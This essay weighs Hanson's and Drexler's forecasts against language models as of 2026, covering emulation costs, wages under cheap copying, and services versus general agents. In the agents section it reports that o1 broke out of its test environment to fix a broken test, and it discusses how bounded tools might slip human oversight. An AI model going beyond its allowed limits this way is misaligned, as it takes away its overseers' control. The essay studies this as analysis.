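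The estimate starts from 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between them. A straightforward program would update every synapse 10,000 times per second of brain time, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Nearly all of these are wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, the number of calculations becomes manageable and memory becomes the main constraint. Binder estimates that holding the current state of every synapse takes 3 to 5 petabytes, while an H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes.

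Dividing one figure by the other gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips, so most of Binder's range depends on programmers finding ways to compress the data. The same data would fit on about 10,000 to 17,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. Binder wrote the main text with help from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware estimates. The result is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

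The assumed level of detail matters more. Binder cites an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ calculations per second might be enough to match the brain's mental work, which is roughly what one H100 can do. An emulation would need tens of thousands of chips because engineers who copy a brain without understanding it don't know which details matter and have to reproduce them all. Hanson's first premise, which made emulation look like the easy route, therefore also makes emulations expensive.

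The hardware would also be expensive. Binder calculates that an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much per hour of work as a professional who costs $200 an hour. This is a strong objection if emulations arrive within a few years, which is the case Binder cares about, but it is much weaker against Hanson, who was not writing about the 2020s. If computing costs halved every two years, the gap would close in 11 to 15 years, before Schons expects a human emulation to exist. Cheaper chips would not help emulations compete with other AI, though, because they would make that AI cheaper too. Binder calculates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulated person could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

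Speed is a further problem for the scenario. In *The Age of Em*, a typical emulation thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. Binder doubts that present hardware could run an emulation at much more than five times human speed, because thousands of chips would have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At 100 times human speed, the chips would have about a microsecond for each step, roughly as long as a message takes to cross the network and back. Specialised hardware might do better, but an economy that doubles every few weeks needs far more than a fivefold speed-up.

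Advanced AI could speed up brain research, so a breakthrough in emulation is still possible well before the 2040s. Binder thinks it would take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year, even with about $10 billion spent on equipment. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them, and a careful team would want to emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The hardest part would be learning how synapses change over hours and days, because the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail require dead tissue, so researchers cannot watch the same synapse change. Emulations developed this way would still arrive after advanced AI, whereas Hanson expected them to come first.

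### The bets as they stand

1a3orn gave this point to Yudkowsky in 2023 because AI seemed well on its way while emulations looked as distant as they had in 2008. 1a3orn considered this only a small update, since both Yudkowsky and Hanson had stressed their uncertainty about timing. The evidence has grown much stronger since. Hanson's premise that emulations would come first has failed by the standard of surprise, even though AI has not yet taken over most human work and nobody can strictly rule out a sudden success with emulation.

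Forecasters also doubt that emulations will come first. Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, has a bet with Hanson on whether emulations will come before "de novo" AGI, meaning AGI not derived from a brain. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the outcome, and in autumn 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. In November 2025 a related Metaculus page, by Aldred (2024), showed a 1% chance that mind uploading would come before AGI. Barnett's page also lists another of Hanson's bets, that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. Forecasters gave him a 1% chance of winning, and OpenAI's revenue passed $1 billion well before the deadline.

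Hanson has nevertheless continued to discuss the scenario. In a restatement of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy to enter its next great acceleration "sometime in the next few centuries", a much longer timeline than most AI forecasters now give. In 2026, ten years after *The Age of Em* came out, he gave a talk on the book at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

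The older bet with Fox may take a surprisingly long time to settle, because it counts human brains as computing power. By Carlsmith's estimate, one brain has roughly as much computing power as one H100. Binder expects the world to have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and there are more than eight billion people. Even if human-level AI controlled every chip, it would therefore have only about half of one per cent as much computing power as humanity. Binder's figures also show the stock of chips growing 2.5-fold in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate, it would overtake the brains in about six years, and Fox could not collect until then.

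## Which predictions about copied workers fit language models

Much of Hanson's emulation economy does not depend on the workers being emulated brains. His wage argument requires only a capable worker that someone can duplicate cheaply, and a language model is a file that a developer can run thousands of times at once. Other parts of the scenario, such as copies who repay loans out of their wages, require workers with human motives and some legal standing. So some of his predictions about copied workers can already be compared with language models, even though nobody has emulated a human brain.

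### Why copying should lower wages

Hanson explained his wage formula in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can quickly make computers for emulations, the wage for each type of job falls to the sum of the hardware cost of one emulated brain, the cost of training an emulation for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If training costs $10 million and there are a million copies, each copy has to earn back only $10. Competition then removes most of what is left above the hardware cost, because as long as copies earn more than they cost, somebody can profit by making another.

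This also limits what a human can earn. Suppose a copy costs c dollars an hour to run and gets through q times as much of some task per hour as a human does. An employer can then buy one human-hour's worth of the task from the copy for c/q dollars, and has no reason to pay a person more:

human hourly wage for the task ≤ c / q

At current prices, this limit can be low. CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026) gives the October price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $20 per million that it writes. Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 in an hour, while a person earns $40 an hour. The agent costs $10 an hour ($8 for reading and $2 for writing), ignoring discounts for rereading the same text. If it does half as much usable work per hour as the person, the person can charge at most $20 for an hour's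 work. If it does four times as much, the limit is $2.50. The person can keep earning $40 an hour only if the agent does no more than a quarter as much.

Cheaper models push the limit lower still. In July, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written (Woolf 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The same hour of work would cost 52 cents, so a model could undercut a person paid $40 an hour while doing just over 1% as much usable work. At these prices, the cost of running a copy rarely protects anyone's pay. People are still employed because models cannot do the whole job, or because employers want someone to check the results. If a $40-an-hour employee spends 15 minutes checking each hour of the Opus agent's work, the total cost of the agent's hour doubles to $20.

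Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* sets the same limit on human wages, since it applies to any cheap substitute for human workers. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, works through a version for the whole economy, starting from a standard production function:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

In this model, total output is Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Since a is less than one, adding workers lowers the wage unless technology or capital grows too. If a is 0.6, a tenfold increase in labour, with everything else fixed, cuts the wage by about 60%. If b is 0.4 and capital also grows tenfold, the wage does not change.

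The result therefore depends on what else grows. Barnett thinks AI could speed up invention enough to keep wages rising for many years. But he expects innovation to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits, leaving a growing population of AI workers to compete for fixed amounts of land and energy. He estimates about a one in three chance that human wages fall below subsistence by 2045. He distinguishes wages from living standards, because people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

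### When AI does only part of a job

All these versions assume that the copy can replace the human almost perfectly. Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, made the assumption explicit in a 2011 Econlib post, written after a conversation in which he and Hanson largely agreed. He wrote that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike because intelligent machines would be "low-cost near-perfect substitutes for humans". He expected humans to still live well because they would own land, capital and large numbers of robots. One commenter, Khoth, pointed out that this would be little comfort to the many people who own none of these.

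Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had already modeled what happens before computers fully replace human workers. In its formal model, the economy consists of many types of job, and doing one better makes the others more valuable. People have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others, so computers take over a few jobs at a time as they get cheaper. While computers do only a small share of the jobs, better computers raise human wages. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Even then, wages could keep rising if customers insist on human service for its own sake, for example because it carries status.

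An example shows why the stage matters. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and AI takes over eight. A worker who does only the other two can serve five times as many customers. The wage limit applies to the eight automated tasks, but the remaining two are now the bottleneck, and people who do them well may earn more than before. If lower prices lead customers to buy five times as much, the number of workers stays the same. If customers buy only twice as much, 40% of the workers are enough. If almost anyone can do the remaining two tasks, pay may fall even though AI has not replaced the job.

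In remarks quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that smart machines would always complement people, though not always the same people. A doctor, for instance, might work mainly as a "therapist, friend, persuader, motivational coach". *Superintelligence 17* objects that once a machine can do everything a human can, it is hard to imagine a human earning more than the machine costs to run.

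Economists also often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it puts no lower limit on wages. Copying makes the problem worse. A surgeon has reason to employ a secretary who types more slowly than she does, because her own hours are scarce. She would lose that reason if she could rent a copy of herself for less than the secretary's pay.

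### Copies, originals, speed and ownership

Language models clearly fit Hanson's prediction that workers would be trained once and copied many times. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, adds that a company that spreads the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to give each one the equivalent of several PhDs and a detailed knowledge of the whole business. But this is weak evidence for Hanson's scenario, because anyone who expected powerful software of any kind, including Yudkowsky, would have expected people to copy it.

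Hanson's more specific prediction that most emulated workers would be short-lived copies has held up surprisingly well. His reason, as he told io9, was that an emulation who works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who also rests for 16. He later called these copies "spurs", and his summary of *The Age of Em* adds that they give up the chance to learn from their tasks. Companies now use AI agents in much the same way. They start each copy from the same trained state, give it a task and stop it when the task is done. Anything the copy learned is lost unless they save notes for the next one. This is much closer to Hanson's spurs than to the single, continuously improving machine in Yudkowsky's scenario.

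The prediction that a few originals would supply most of the copies held only in part. In 1994 Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, and in *The Age of Em* most wages go to 1,000 clans. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between models by changing one line of code. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the top ten versions took 88% of the revenue in a typical week. That is even more concentrated than Hanson's economy, though OpenRouter does not cover large companies' private contracts or the developers' own chat products.

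However, Hanson expected the early winners to stay ahead. Early uploads would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record, which would make them hard to displace. In the mailing-list message *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) also argued that most of the first uploads would be corporate projects with a first-mover advantage. Companies do control the leading language models, but individual models do not lead for long. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls to about 4% a year later. Newer models from other developers take about four fifths of the lost share.

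Better models have come out in that time, but the old model's weights have not deteriorated. The old model does not necessarily earn less money either, because the marketplace's revenue grows about twelvefold in a typical leading version's first year. The developer's know-how also lasts longer than any one model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that know-how loses around 40 to 50% of its value a year, while a version loses 96%. A developer's family of models is the closest thing in today's market to a lasting clan, but the early-winner advantage that Hanson described has not held for individual trained models.

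Hanson's prediction that customers could buy extra speed holds in part, but over a tiny fraction of the range he had in mind and at a higher price per token. In his scenario, running an emulation twice as fast takes twice as much hardware, so an hour of thinking costs the same however quickly it happens. *The Age of Em* assumes this holds up to about a million times human speed. OpenAI's Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, according to CodeReport Global. Since OpenAI charges by the token, a customer who gets 2.5 times as many tokens per hour at double the rate pays five times as much per hour. Under Hanson's rule, the price per token would not have risen. Part of the reason it does is that a model generates tokens one at a time, which limits how far extra chips can speed up a single answer.

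Language models differ most from Hanson's workers in who owns them. His uploads agree to be copied, borrow money for their hardware and repay it from their wages. Language models earn nothing, and the developers who own them keep what customers pay. Hanson allowed for owned workers too. He told io9 that supply and demand cannot settle whether emulations would be slaves or free citizens, and in his formal model wages fall the same way whether machines repay their own debts or belong to investors. He also thought slavery would bring in little profit once wages were near subsistence.

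Hanson's prediction that copies would own themselves and earn wages has therefore failed for the copied workers that exist, though it can't yet be tested for emulations. Customers' payments for language models go to the companies that own them and their shareholders, as in Bostrom's version, rather than to the copies. Bostrom's conclusion that capital earns everything can't be tested yet either, because people still earn wages for most of the work. Hanson's 1994 advice to diversify applies whether the income goes to the copies or their owners, and he added in a footnote that it would also apply if AI came before uploads.

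### Caplan's objection

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016), a short assessment of the book, Caplan argued that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI, because people would choose "robot-like humans to emulate". He thought it was silly to discuss their love lives or religion. Hanson also expected investors to select strongly for capable people who would work for very little, but he thought their emulations would still be recognisably human.

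Nobody has selected a person to emulate, so there is no direct test of this, but events do support Caplan's view of what buyers want. Developers train language models to follow instructions and be helpful, and customers pay for finished work without needing a worker who has a family or a faith. The basic economics of copying also turned out to apply without emulations. But if emulations differed only modestly from other AI, more of Hanson's scenario would probably have carried over. Its loans, wages and clan loyalty depend on the worker being some kind of person, and they have no real counterpart among language models. An emulation would also cost far more to run than a language model, at least on present hardware.

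Caplan thought humans would remain in charge of politics and business as long as AI was psychologically robot-like, but that human-like emulations would probably turn on the people around them within a human generation. Training models on human writing blurs that distinction, because the models can reproduce human attitudes without having lived a human life. The safety part of his objection therefore remains open, though the commercial part has held up fairly well.

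### Prices have fallen much faster than pay

The cost of the copies has fallen. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter fell more slowly, by about 70% a year, and that the fall came from new models entering the market rather than price cuts on old ones. The prices companies pay have followed a similar path. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price of tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026, based on data from the expense-management company Ramp.

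Competition is part of the reason, as Hanson's formula implies. Woolf notes that, by OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro without its 80% price cut. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Renting AI chips became more expensive over the same period, and Phillips concludes that the industry is charging less than its costs and that the gap is growing. The two price trends alone do not prove this, because a more efficient model can produce more tokens per hour of chip time. Still, the price of the models' own work is the closest thing so far to a subsistence wage.

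Human pay for the work models do has not dropped steeply, though it should have by now if models were near-perfect substitutes for workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, examined US payroll records up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI, and the adjustment they did see was mostly in employment rather than base pay. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it had grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

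The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, which may be easier than cutting the pay of existing staff. It is largest where AI use tends to automate tasks, and the affected jobs rely heavily on knowledge learned from books and written procedures. Jobs that depend on experience have held up better, much as one would expect if AI does only part of the work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

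National figures show even less. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that since 2022 the US unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, so exposure to AI does not explain the overall rise. The review also cites Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms report any effect of AI on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spend their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings.

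Companies increasingly cite AI when they announce layoffs, but according to the review, some economists and industry leaders doubt these claims. Some companies seem instead to be cutting jobs to free up money for AI investment or to undo pandemic over-hiring. But layoffs don't include the jobs that companies quietly decide not to fill, and human resources executives say AI's effects are easier to see there.

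The simplest explanation for steady pay is that AI has been far from a perfect substitute for human workers. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Newer models may well do much better, but AI failed about that often for most of the period these job figures cover. The claim that copying drives human wages down to the cost of a copy cannot yet be tested for the economy as a whole, because it assumes a level of substitution that has not been reached.

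Treating every wage that stays high as proof that substitution is still incomplete would make the claim impossible to disprove. A fair test needs an occupation in which AI does the whole job and customers accept the result. If human pay there stayed well above c/q for years, with no law or customer preference keeping it high, the argument would have failed.

Customer service may be the first large occupation to provide such a test. According to SIEPR, employment of early-career customer service representatives has fallen notably since ChatGPT's launch, while employment of older representatives has stayed fairly stable or grown. The review also describes a large call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novice and less-skilled agents, but did not improve the work of the most skilled. The AI there was still helping people do the job, so the limit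 of c/q did not yet apply to their pay.

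## AI as many services or as one general agent

The AI assistant in that call centre is close to what Drexler expected most AI to look like. It helps its user with one kind of work and has no goals that outlast the call. Drexler called this a service, meaning a bounded task that a system performs for a client. The client can be a person or another program, so developers can build large services out of smaller ones. A self-driving car, for example, relies on separate services for perceiving the road, planning and steering.

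Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended this picture to AI of any ability under the name "comprehensive AI services". The model combines four claims, and some of them could be right while others are wrong:

1. Developers deliver AI as bounded services. Some of the products are agents, but they have limited jobs.

2. General ability belongs to the whole collection of services, even if no single system in it can do everything.

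3. AI improves AI by automating research, and no system has to rewrite itself.

4. A single general agent has no compelling extra value, because the collection can already do whatever people would want from it.

If AI can eventually speed up every human task, and the tasks of AI research are human tasks, then AI can eventually speed up all of AI research. This doesn't require an agent that is trying to become more intelligent, and Drexler accepted that it could make progress extremely fast.

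He also distinguished learning from competence. People learn while they work, but an advanced AI doesn't have to. A developer can pool the experience of many copies, train an improved version centrally, test it and then release it as a fixed product. A thousand cars that share their data gain experience a thousand times as fast as one car. The released version can be highly competent without learning anything more, and customers get the same system that the developer tested.

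### What he predicted and what he recommended

Drexler's slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, from a January 2019 workshop in Puerto Rico, call the model "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought developers were already working this way, and he recommended it because engineers can test components with known jobs separately and have rival systems check each other's work. He hoped people would adopt this approach to safety more readily because it fit the industry's habits.

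This affects how to score him. If companies build powerful general agents, they have ignored his advice, but the advice may still have been good. Such agents would not by themselves refute his forecast either. He wrote that so many people wanted artificial general intelligence that somebody would probably build it "unless actively prevented". He claimed that they would do so out of curiosity and old ambitions, and that economic and military competition did not require it.

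Drexler also defined services very broadly. He included general-purpose agents that worked for a client, and even the building of dangerous agents. On the loosest reading, his model fits almost any future in which AI does things for people, so no evidence could count against it. But his more specific predictions could turn out to be wrong. He expected different services to come from substantially different systems, and buyers to have little reason to prefer a general agent.

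### One model, many services

The claim about delivery has held up well. OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, and the other leading developers now sell access to their models in much the same way. A request through an API is about as bounded as a service can be, since the model retains nothing from the exchange unless the customer's software sends it again. This supports Drexler over the one-project picture, in which the leader keeps its best tools for itself, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool did. The leading companies hold back some of their strongest models but sell others nearly as good to almost anyone who pays.

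Drexler did not expect a single general model behind the API. In the report he wrote that translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and computer hacking would be, or readily could be, "substantially distinct computational systems". He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating English into French. In his 2018 talk he went further and said that training one system on everything in the world was not "a coherent idea". He asked what developers would reward a system for if it had to master organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots.

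Language models turned out to be an answer to that question. A chemistry textbook and a Greek grammar are both text, so predicting the next piece of text can be the objective for both. Tennis needs other kinds of data, but developers have since trained similar networks on images, sound and the movements of robots.

Anyone who accepted those passages in 2019 would have been very surprised by what followed. One model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, and many services sold separately use the same weights with different instructions. The claim that general ability belongs to the collection of services was wrong about how that ability arrived.

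Some of Drexler's related expectations did better. His favourite example was a translation system with extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives that only translates text. He used it to argue that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow job, and companies now use language models this way. He also expected neural networks to use ordinary software, such as physics simulators and programs for symbolic mathematics, much as people do, and today's agents routinely do this.

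His evidence for specialisation included a 2017 translation system in which one network passed fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. Many large language models now contain such experts. But these experts divide the work within one system, which is different from a collection of services. They specialise in patterns in the text rather than in jobs such as chemistry, and nobody can buy one separately.

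### Drexler's own review in 2023

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler commented section by section on most of the report. He concluded that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were far from anything he had anticipated. The table lists his comments on the arguments most relevant here and what has happened since.

| Argument in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 | By December 2026 |
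|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research without modifying itself | Consistent with events; models were already producing training data for other models | AI writes most of the leading developers' code, but each new model is still a separate product |
| A system can learn without acting, and act without learning | Strengthened, since language models learn a great deal from text alone | Weaker on learning, because developers now also train models by having them carry out tasks |
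| Specialised systems supply specialised services | He had expected this, but one general technology supplies many services | One model covers even more kinds of work |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | This had happened | Models can predict approval well but do not always act accordingly |
| General agents have no compelling value | They may be easier to reach than he had thought, and people will probably build them | Agents are a major product |
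| A general agent is more complex to build than a set of services | Significantly weakened, but not decisively | Weaker still, since a developer can turn a general model into an agent with little extra software |

The last two rows contain Drexler's main concessions. In 2019 he argued that a general agent would be no simpler than separate services, because it would need all their functions plus whatever was needed to integrate them. This would be a strong argument if engineers had to build each function separately, but training on text produced many of them together. Drexler had hoped that the safer design, separate services, would also be easier to build, but language models removed much of that advantage.

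Drexler instead concluded from the same facts that general ability makes specialisation easier. A company that wants a legal assistant can adapt a general model through instructions or a little extra training, which costs far less than starting from nothing. He is right, but most services based on language models are made by narrowing an all-purpose system, which reverses the order he described in 2019. He wrote then that structure comes from putting components together, and warned against thinking of it as dividing up a single all-purpose system.

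The claim about AI research has fared best. Developers have built something closer to an automated research department than to Yudkowsky's self-improving machine. Models write code, generate training examples and grade other models' answers, and the developer then trains a successor. The main difference from Drexler's account is that he expected a range of specialised research tools, but one general model now does many of these jobs. If a company's models do most of the work of building its next one, the process may also come to look more like self-improvement, though the company, not a single machine, would be improving itself.

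The 2023 review is limited as an assessment of how well the report held up. Drexler was judging his own work, mostly at the level of abstraction where it did best. He also left out 12 of the report's 40 sections because they were too broad or outside the article's focus. One of these argued that competition gives leaders little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, a claim central to the dispute over agents.

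### Why tools might become agents

The best-known case against relying on bounded tools is Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, before Drexler's report. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky pointed out that tools and agents can begin with the same step, calculating what action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries the action out. Since programmers can separate calculating from acting, he thought people should expect advanced AI to take the form of tools.

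Gwern had two objections, one about economics and one about intelligence. The economic one is that people want to arrive at their destination, and advice about the route is only a substitute. Waiting for a person to approve each action also becomes more costly as AI gets faster. Suppose a person's checks take up a share h of the time a job needs, and AI makes the rest of the job k times as fast. Then:

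overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / k)

If a person's checking takes up half the time a job needs, a better AI can at most double the job's speed. Removing the person also saves a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. If the AI takes 57 minutes to do a job and a person takes three minutes to check it, removing the person saves only 5% of the time. Once the AI takes three minutes, removing the person saves half. The person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and chess programs played as teams. As the programs improved, people's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, began to lose games that the programs might have won.

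The objection about intelligence is that being able to act also helps a system think. A system can get better answers if it chooses which parts of a problem to examine, how long to spend on them, what to look up and what data to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern argued that, given enough experience, an agent should always do at least as well as a tool, because it can also choose to do nothing.

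Early language models fit this second argument poorly. GPT-3 gained its abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how one would train a pure tool, yet it could do a much wider range of tasks than systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). One reply to Gwern was therefore that tools and agents would specialise, with a very large predictive model supplying most of the intelligence and a thinner layer using it to act. Gwern's essay now includes the remark that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers went on to work this way, training models on text first and adding reinforcement learning afterwards.

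Since OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, the evidence has shifted towards Gwern's view. Models now give better answers because they spend longer on harder problems, search for information, run programs and check their results before answering. The reply about specialisation was partly right, since these models are still built on prediction, but the strongest systems combine prediction with these actions.

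Drexler and Gwern were closer than Gwern's essay suggests. The essay lists Drexler's report as an argument that narrow tools will win out economically, but Drexler never wanted to do without agents. In the 2018 talk, he said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world and is best thought of as directed towards goals. By that definition, many useful services are agents. He also accepted that the need for speed would push people to delegate tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields. He thought people would keep control of strategy because it unfolds more slowly, the stakes are higher, and those in charge do not want to give up their power. They would ask AI systems for options and choose among them. Gwern expected the pressure to remove people to extend to these higher-level decisions too.

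### The arrival of agents, 2024 to 2026

Within weeks of the API's opening in 2020, somebody had connected a language model to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself as an agent. The basic design of these agents is still simple. A program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes a command. The program runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model for the next command, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. The model often has the same weights as the one used to answer ordinary questions through the API.

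These early agents were unreliable because errors build up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will complete the same task 90% of the time and a 200-step task about 37% of the time. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore allows tasks about ten times as long, and an agent that corrects its own mistakes can handle even longer ones. This helps explain why agents went from curiosities to useful products so quickly, although the models were improving gradually.

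In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its model Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the pointer and typing. OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Operator, in January 2025, and both companies began selling programming agents that year. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says developers are trying to make their models more agentic because their users want it.

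By 2026 the jobs had become very large. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, with one engineer supervising. Nobody could have read each line carefully before approving it at that rate, so Gwern's economic argument applies in full. The engineer can set the aim and check the results, but cannot approve every action.

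Mathematics provides an example with many agents. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) covers a proof by a team of agents that used an internal version of Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4. The conjecture is a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the team, and a computer checked the main theorems.

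Gwern was right that customers would want agents and give them more and more freedom. But both of these jobs also look like Drexler's bounded services. In each, a person chose the goal, the work had a clear end, there was a way to check the product, and the agent didn't need a lasting purpose of its own.

The claim that general agents have no compelling value therefore held only in part. Unlike a narrow service, a general agent can do many kinds of work and might pursue open-ended goals. The breadth has proved extremely valuable, contrary to what Drexler expected, but there is much less evidence of demand for open-ended goals. Commenters on his 2023 review suggested that agents with such goals might appeal to people who want an AI to make money for them with almost no supervision, and to armed forces that need to react faster than an enemy. Drexler had acknowledged in 2019 that agents built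 to maximise money would be an especially difficult problem.

Bounded goals also turned out to offer less protection than Drexler had hoped. He argued that strong optimisation for a limited task keeps a system focused on it, so that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model was trying to finish a limited task, and it needed no wider ambition to go outside the intended limits. Limiting a system's goal does not automatically limit the means it uses, and a system under stronger pressure to succeed may look harder for a way around an obstacle.

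### How the first critics did

Richard Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) was that very powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted that many tasks would divide neatly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He could not see how to split that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service.

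He also noted that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services needed similar faculties, combining them in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. This was probably the most accurate objection of the period. A language model uses the same knowledge of language and the world for legal questions, programming and essays, and it can often learn a new task from instructions and a few examples.

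Ngo was less accurate about the route to general AI. He thought developers would probably reach superhuman general AI with open-ended agents, noting that many researchers expected to train such agents by trial and error in simulated worlds. Instead, general competence came first from predicting text. He also agreed with Drexler that services would replace people in most mentally difficult jobs well before any single system surpassed people at nearly everything. For example, he imagined a system that imitates lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. Neither milestone has been reached, so the predicted order cannot be judged yet. But it looks less likely than it did in 2019, because models with very general abilities have arrived while people still do most jobs.

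Ngo argued that once AI services are common and a chief executive can no longer improve on their strategic advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive. It might then join its systems together and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, but companies have not generally done it. Ngo also worried that the "overseer", a service that combines the others, might be hard to keep within bounds because it would need broad knowledge, skill at planning and long periods of operation. Lead agents that divide a job among other agents are now common, though their authority usually ends when the job does.

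Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, also from January 2019, made the long report much easier to discuss. Drexler had argued that reinforcement learning is a way to produce agents, and that a finished agent does not go on seeking the rewards used in training. Shah objected in the summary that the usual worry concerns agents that learn or plan while people are using them. Even an agent with fixed weights could do this if it had an external memory. Two years later he held this view more strongly.

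Drexler's claim that an agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works has held up, but the agent can write notes, save them to a file and act on them later. The same trained model may therefore behave differently at the end of a long job than at the beginning. Drexler's point about testing the product before release is still useful, but testing the weights alone does not cover everything the agent may learn while working.

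Hanson (2019) approached the question as an economist. *How lumpy AI services?* began with Marx and Engels, who predicted that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giants running the whole economy. Hanson likened this to the common expectation that wars naturally end with one empire ruling everyone. He generally expected AI progress not to be "lumpy", or dominated by a few big innovations. The post therefore challenged Drexler's opponents more than Drexler. If the services in an ordinary economy do not all merge into one firm, people who expect AI services to merge into one system need to explain why AI is different.

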